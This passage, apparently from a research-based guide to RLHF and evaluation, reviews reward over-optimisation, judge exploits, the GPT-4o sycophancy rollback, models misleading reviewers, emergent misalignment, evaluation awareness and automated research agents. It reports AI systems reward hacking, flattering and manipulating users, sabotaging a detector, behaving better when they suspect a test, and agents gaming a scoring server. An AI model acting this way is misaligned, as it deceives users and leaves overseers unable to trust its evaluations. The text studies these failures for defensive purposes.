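| Llama, with Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model's scores reliably separated true statements from false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so the policies trained with it produced made-up details. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, so the policies trained with it explained how to look up the answer without giving it. Anyone who looked only at the last column might have mistaken this for honesty.

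The prompts used in training and for the gold score rarely included factual questions, so the average could stay level while one of the models almost stopped answering them. The policies had under 2 billion parameters, and the gold score came from models rather than people, so the percentages won't carry over to larger systems. Two reward models of matched accuracy, trained on data from the same pool, produced opposite faults, which is a more useful result than the percentages.

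The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO, which has no separate reward model, still gets worse in a similar way when it moves the policy far enough from its starting point.

### What slows it down

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score at a given KL distance was the same with or without the penalty. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with making the gold score level off instead of falling, and when they loosened it, the score did drop slightly after its peak.

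Both remedies limit how much the policy changes, but not which behaviors change. A small, targeted change can do a lot of damage while adding little KL divergence, and the policies in the table learned their habits with the KL penalty on. Early stopping also requires knowing when quality peaks. The proxy score keeps rising after that point, so people have to judge answers from several checkpoints to find it.

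How far a policy can safely move depends on how many labels the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model of preference training:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and only risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, extra labels add little. Going from 320 comparisons to 320,000 raises log M from 5.8 to 12.7, which allows roughly 2.2 times the KL budget and 1.5 times the gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

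The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about how good the answers were. Fresh labels on the current policy's answers break that assumption, because earlier labels have already shaped those answers. Fresh labels also train the reward model on answers it is likely to score wrongly, such as the first 500-word ones.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the total gain is

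k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The last term is the benefit of fresh labels. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so returns diminish quickly. Label noise, which affects α, does as much harm as before. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers didn't test.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and simulated labels. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, because policies that continued from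 an over-optimised one often failed to recover.

The new reward model may not stay reliable for long either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores improved with every update, but each time the policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust. This is another reason to include a comment box in a review tool.

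Random checks during training may help too. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of some answers with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was far too high. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty gave a win rate about 4 points higher than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large. Targeting suspicious answers worked no better per check than choosing at random, and there were early signs that the policy learned to stay just below the level that triggered a check. The gold models did the checking in this study. A run as long as the main ones produces 307,200 answers, so checking 20% by hand would take about 61,000 human labels.

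### A judge that accepted almost nothing

Over-optimisation can also happen suddenly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on reasoning problems in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained the kind of phrase that opens a solution but no solution, and the judge still gave them full marks.

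The researchers then submitted ten near-empty answers of this sort to several judges on five sets of problems. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted only 13%, so a bigger judge wasn't necessarily safer. Prompting the smaller model to reason step by step and using a majority vote raised its acceptance rate to 40%.

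To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two judges on the combined set. These judges accepted the near-empty answers 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and 2.9% and 5.4% in their worst cases. The smaller judge agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

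Most of that improvement seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier judge, built on the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the 160,000 examples without the fragments, already averaged 1.1%. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The repair was tested on answers that weren't in the training data, but they were a fixed list. A policy in training keeps generating new answers, and some may exploit another weakness in the judge even if it has learned to reject empty openings.

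This failure is easy to detect, even without a trained reviewer, because the answers are missing. Answer length collapsed and KL divergence rose sharply, so a simple alarm on either would have stopped the run.

### When users supply the score

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people, but like a judge's verdicts, they enter the training data in large numbers and without review. Users also sometimes give higher ratings to responses that agree with their wrong suggestions. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, neither reward model gave extra points for this, so the policies didn't become more likely to do it.

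OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

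Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned with tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

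The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, plan an optional early trial for some updates, and announce even subtle changes. The explanation of what went wrong comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed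 to the sycophancy is uncertain.

The A/B test couldn't have caught the problem because it used much the same measure as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test. That makes Meta's decision not to train its chat models directly on thumbs-up ratings look sensible.

An average score can also hide harm to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A small random audit could easily miss this behaviour. Filtering the training data with a judge helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that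 the judge didn't catch.

Users' written complaints are more useful than their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because they give a reason, which a reviewer can check against the conversation. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find messages in real conversations where users show satisfaction or dissatisfaction with an answer. If a customer writes "I asked about laptops, not phones", the disappointing answer becomes the rejected one, and a model writes a new answer that takes the complaint into account. Complaints still come only from people who bother to make them, and the chosen answer needs the same scrutiny as any other machine-written correction.

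A coordinated group of users could also rate answers dishonestly to push a model towards behaviour the group wants.

### Whether reviewers would notice

Human reviewers can easily spot an empty answer and have a fair chance of spotting a sycophantic one, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such answers more common.

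In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then had 35 people check the first kind of answer within three minutes and ten programming students check the second within ten. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF |
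|---|---|---|
| Questions on a text, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a text, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper gives the first and last increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 60% in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the share of correct answers barely changed, so a team relying on these reviewers would have concluded that the training had worked.

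The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's faulty programs passed all three to five tests that a student typically wrote, whereas the old model's faulty programs usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so their faults were harder to find by reading. On the text questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

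In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the text task. During training, the policy received only roughly the first 482 tokens of texts that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from that portion. The reward model received none of the text. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly more often, and the reward model could not assess whether its answers were correct, so training could only make the answers more persuasive.

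The critics then trained a newer model with the general reward model and gave both the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They ran only this one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also found milder versions of the same fault in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

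*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers don't have time to read a long document for every answer.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF. The original paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing text. But people did accept more wrong answers, and the conditions that led to this aren't unusual. A feedback queue that exports summaries, drops earlier turns or leaves out the source document creates the same conditions for its reviewers and reward model. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled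 people far less often.

Human review is therefore not enough if reviewers can only judge how an answer reads because they lack the source text or can't run the code. The team should also establish the correct answers for some items independently, through a slow expert check or a full set of tests, so that it can measure how often reviewers accept false answers. Rising approval is a warning sign if this rate also rises from one model version to the next.

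### Cheating that spreads

A policy that learns to cheat on one kind of task may learn something more general. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), published by Anthropic in November 2025, is the main study of this. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating.

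The model began to misbehave on tests that its training hadn't covered at about the same time as it learned to cheat. When researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Three remedies worked. One was to stop the cheating, for example by closing loopholes in the tests. Another was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered agent tasks as well as chat. The third was to add a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on human writing associates cheating with being untrustworthy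 in general, and that permission breaks this association.

The experiment's documents and choice of tasks made cheating more likely than usual, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It still gives teams a reason to take faulty test programs more seriously. If a model finds a way to pass without solving the problem, the team should remove the affected answers from the queue and repair the test before the next round, even if the task is minor.

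## What happens to an evaluation after its results are used for training

A test score is useful because it helps predict how a model will answer new questions. Training on the test's results makes the score a less reliable predictor, and the score can keep rising after it predicts very little.

### Three ways to use up a test

Suppose the team writes 100 questions to test whether its model relies on outdated information. Like the laptop question, each one describes a made-up shop whose reference answer contradicts its current policy. Training can spoil this test in three ways.

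The most familiar is test contamination, in which test items enter the training data and the model learns their answers.

The test's format and scenarios can also enter the training data even when the test questions are held out. If the team trains on 80 of the questions and tests on the other 20, no question appears in both sets. But every question has a shop, a reference answer and a policy that contradicts it, so the model can learn to follow the policy whenever a question has this structure. It will probably pass the 20 test questions but may still rely on an outdated web page when a real customer asks about something else.

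Finally, the judge that scores the test may also supply the reward by labeling the training pairs. Any habit the model learns from that judge's mistakes will then raise its test score, even on questions unrelated to its training data.

The team removed duplicates when it built its queue, but this deals only with repeated items. A text search will find a second copy of the laptop question, and a good search will also find a paraphrase. It will miss the remaining 20 shop questions because their wording is new. Searching the prompts also can't reveal a problem with the judge.

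### Learning how tests are built

A model may score safer on a test without training on its scenarios if it has read enough about how people design tests. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge "evaluation meta-knowledge" in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They generated about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven traits that are common in evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and answers that a program can check. The documents did not reproduce test items.

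The researchers trained three open models on the documents by ordinary next-word prediction, then ran them on safety benchmarks. For comparison, they trained two of the models on random web pages. For the third, Nemotron, they used a comparison model from earlier research. The table shows how often each version refused requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents:

| Model | Before training | After documents about tests | Comparison model |
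|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | 9.7% | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% |

Nemotron and Qwen refused far more often, but GLM refused less often. In scenarios designed to elicit harmful acts such as blackmail, Nemotron's rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. GLM's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but random web pages lowered it to 8.0%, so knowledge of tests can't explain that drop.

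Even among answers in which the model never mentioned being tested, refusals rose by an average of about 9 percentage points for both Nemotron and Qwen. A team that searched the answers for remarks about tests would therefore have missed the effect, as would a team that searched the training data for copied items.

It is less certain that the better scores were misleading. Training on documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas might make a model more careful everywhere, and the study measured behaviour only on benchmarks. One benchmark has separate results for hypothetical and real prompts. Nemotron's refusal rate rose by 8.5 percentage points on the hypothetical prompts but only 0.5 points on the real ones, which fits it having learned to recognise artificial situations. Qwen's rose by 15 points on both, which fits a general increase in caution. Nemotron also refused 12.2% of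 a set of harmless prompts, up from 4.5%, so part of its change would be a nuisance to users.

A feedback queue could teach a model the same thing more directly, because every pair taken from a safety test looks like a test and has the safe answer marked as chosen. Deckenbach and colleagues didn't train on preference pairs, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it would add to the effect of anything the model had read about tests during pretraining.

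### When the model suspects a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. This awareness can change what they do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments that Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, ran with OpenAI. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks.

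Two Anthropic models from autumn 2025 show how hard it is to find the cause. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from its blackmail and sabotage scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's system card (the test report published with its release). The model acted deceptively only twice, while earlier Claude models had consistently crossed ethical lines. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely to consider that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

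Anthropic then suppressed the internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent that a scenario was artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Its good scores were therefore only partly a reaction to being tested.

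As Hobbhahn understands it, Sonnet 4.5 acquired its awareness of being tested mostly during alignment fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 was trained with a different procedure, but its verbalised awareness also rose during training and ended at a similar level, according to the system card passage Hobbhahn quotes. This suggests that training prompts resembling the tests may not fully explain the awareness.

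The tests that UK AISI ran on an early version of Opus 4.5 complicate the comparison. Anthropic's card for the model reports these results:

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, without reasoning | 26.5% | 12.7% |
| Mentions being tested, with reasoning | 36.3% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy when asked to tell tests from real use | baseline | 2 to 3 points higher |

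The early version talked about tests half as often but was slightly better at recognising them. Evaluators can therefore be wrongly reassured when a model mentions tests less often. The released version mentioned tests somewhat more than the early one. Anthropic also found that, as training progressed, storytelling-related features became more active during the blackmail and sabotage scenarios. It suggests that the model may increasingly have treated these scenarios as fiction.

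The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of test-like prompts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI in March 2026, gives better evidence that awareness can grow without such prompts. It examines part of o3's training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities before any safety training. This stage included no alignment tasks, but the share of answers on alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

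Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in evaluation awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, its reasoning stayed about the same length while its remarks about grading and oversight became more common. Incentives mattered more. In another scenario, awareness increased over training when OpenAI told the model that a score above some threshold would stop its deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would stop it. In a separate experiment that Hobbhahn describes, researchers removed every training example that mentioned a test, and awareness still rose.

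Later alignment training had uneven effects. In the log scenario, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop mentioning the grader. In a scenario that rewards deliberate underperformance, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI is working with Apollo Research to find out how this reasoning develops and how to reduce it. Training against a model's reasoning may teach it to hide what it is doing, so developers have good reason to keep that reasoning away from automated graders whose scores become rewards.

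According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, verbalised awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models, and the model's internal representations could largely be used to tell tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### A3, from one failure to a retrained model

If a model can learn the look of a test, a system that writes its own tests and trains on them needs particular care. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that takes a single example of bad behaviour and produces a retrained model with very little human involvement:

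1. The target model describes the failure and suggests why the prompt caused it. This becomes the first hypothesis, which defines a category of prompts likely to cause the same failure.
2. The agent proposes new hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. It can see which earlier hypotheses caused failures and which harmless prompts the model wrongly refused.
3. For each hypothesis, a test generator writes 20 harmful prompts, and the agent makes 20 harmless versions of them. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses give roughly 2,000 to 2,400 prompts.
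4. The agent splits the data into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The validation prompts come from the same hypotheses as the training prompts, while the final test uses hypotheses that are clearly different.
5. A second agent fine-tunes the model on good answers, mixed with ordinary training data so that the model doesn't lose other skills. It reads the results and tries new settings, 30 times in the main experiments.

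The goal was a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few needless refusals as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. To make judging easier, its prompt specified whether each request was unsafe and what a good answer should do.

One experiment addressed sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B, which tended to give up a correct answer when the user objected. After training, it failed on 5.3% of the final test prompts and was overly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%.

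That is a substantial improvement, with almost no change on the capability benchmarks. But a team relying on A3's own test would have thought the problem nearly solved, while an outside test still found it in two answers out of five. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, A3's final test used the same prompt generator and judge as its training data, and holding back whole hypotheses made only the scenarios new.

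A3 also works better on some models than others. Llama 3.1 8B lost other skills so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to protect them, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than 2%. Llama's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 46% to 12% with the fixed settings that worked for Qwen.

### Agents that turn a test into a target

A3 follows a fixed procedure, while other agents invent their own training methods and use a test score to decide which ones to keep. The score then influences the model even though no test item enters its training data.

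Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a trained model that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

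The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, because the agents used the scores to choose which method to try next. Some agents repeated the same training with different random seeds and kept the run with the highest score. Others worked out a few of the hidden labels from changes in the score, or found shortcuts that made the weak model's labels unnecessary.

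None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions worked only at extremely low limits, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team disqualified the gamed entries it detected.

The results became weaker as the methods moved further from the original test. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, one method gained half a point, which was within the noise. The short account calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect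 the gain was so small because they didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) had a more careful design. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, wrote training methods and tried them on small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card.

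The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that produced their score but couldn't see the test items. A further benchmark for each problem was hidden from them entirely, behind operating-system permissions. A monitoring model read the code of every method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

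share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.40. A method that fails to improve one benchmark at all scores zero.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

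The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for the tests on larger models and in Petri. Choosing a method by its score makes that score overstate how good the method is. The study's benchmarks have about 200 items on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about nine points better than it was. The Petri results are more trustworthy because the researchers didn't select the methods by their Petri scores.

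Using several benchmarks worked much better than using one. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks those teams hadn't worked on. None of these runs had test items in the training data.

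Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a better model. For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| At the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
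| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. In the upper half, benchmark scores kept rising but audit results barely changed. The researchers say it is an open question whether progress stops or only slows, since four methods per problem are too few to tell.

The check on other abilities was also weak. The agents' winning methods had to maintain scores on knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, but the check rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic's statement that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities is therefore too strong.

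Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on every problem. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the human proposals. The best methods there were much closer, with Claude's 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents had around 150 attempts.

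A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had only repeated a run, hoping to get a better score by luck, and none of the 39 became a reported method. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, close to the released model's 72%. But Petri both guided the agent and measured the result, so the 65% figure is probably too high. The researchers rejected any data that made the model appear more aware of being tested. A judge had to detect this awareness in the conversations, so a model that recognised tests without showing it would have passed, as Nemotron and Qwen might have in the experiment on evaluation meta-knowledge.

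Chen and colleagues list further limits. Their method needs a benchmark or an automated audit, so it can't help with failures that nobody knows how to measure. None of the tests directly measures behaviour in real use, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Safeguards that keep a test useful

The first precaution is to reserve whole scenario families before anything enters the feedback queue. Suppose the invented team's 400 prompts fall into 20 families of 20, such as returns, invoices and travel bookings. If the team reserves 80 prompts at random, the chance that a given family has none reserved is about 1%, so nearly every family will have prompts in both the reserved set and the feedback queue. Reserving four complete families keeps each family in one or the other.

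The team has to reserve the prompt families before review begins, because reviewers learn from what they see. If the adjudicator examines a disputed answer from a reserved family and rewrites the judge's instructions because of it, that family has influenced training even though none of its prompts entered the training data. But reserving four families makes the result depend heavily on which four the team picked, so the team should choose different ones for later tests.

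A3 split its data this way, and its results still looked much better on its own final test than on the outside benchmark. The families need to differ in more than topic. Some of the hidden benchmarks in the August study were new scenarios from a familiar benchmark, while others used a different dataset or a different kind of task. Benchmarks with a different dataset or task are harder to pass by learning a format. No split can help if the model has learned what tests look like from the general text it was trained on.

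A team should also measure the model with a grader that didn't supply the rewards. This would have made A3's final test more convincing, and in the August study it revealed a discrepancy, as the Petri audit results levelled off while the benchmark scores kept rising. But the April agents gamed a server that used correct labels, so a second grader on the same questions wouldn't have solved the problem. Solving it required new data and less feedback. A different grader also doesn't help when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, since any grader would see the same good behaviour.

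Developers can retire test scenarios that have become too familiar. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company declined to report full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often said that it was being tested, and the suite was many similar versions of three basic stories. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't say so.

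A high score on a retired test means little because the questions are familiar, but a sudden drop still suggests that a new version has got worse in some way. Retiring a test doesn't undo what training has already selected for. OpenAI points out that when developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and train until the model passes them, they may favour models that misbehave only when they aren't being monitored. Replacing the tests more often could speed up this selection if every new test is built from failures that monitoring caught.

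New tests written by people can show whether an improvement depends on the style of machine-written prompts. Anthropic measured sycophancy in Sonnet 4.5 with four machine-written test sets and a smaller handwritten one, and the model improved on both kinds. But Sonnet 4.5 often suspected it was being tested in the blackmail scenarios, which were also handwritten, so human authorship alone doesn't keep a test from looking like one.

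Realistic tests are hard to build. UK AISI built a tool whose records of harmless coding tasks were hard for models to distinguish from real use. Its sabotage scenarios were also more realistic than those of the basic version of Petri. Hobbhahn reports that accurate details can make a test less convincing, because models are wrong about things such as the current date. One OpenAI model did not accept that the successor named in the test existed, so his team had to change the whole scenario.

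Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making tests resemble real use and keeping both the test items and descriptions of the test method out of training data. Complete secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking a developer's results, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the method after the test is retired.

The hypothetical team can most easily get realistic tests from its own recent traffic. Before each release, someone could write new prompts based on conversations from the past few weeks, leaving out personal details, and use them in the blind comparison of the old and new models. After the team decides, the prompts can go into the feedback queue, and the next release gets a new set.
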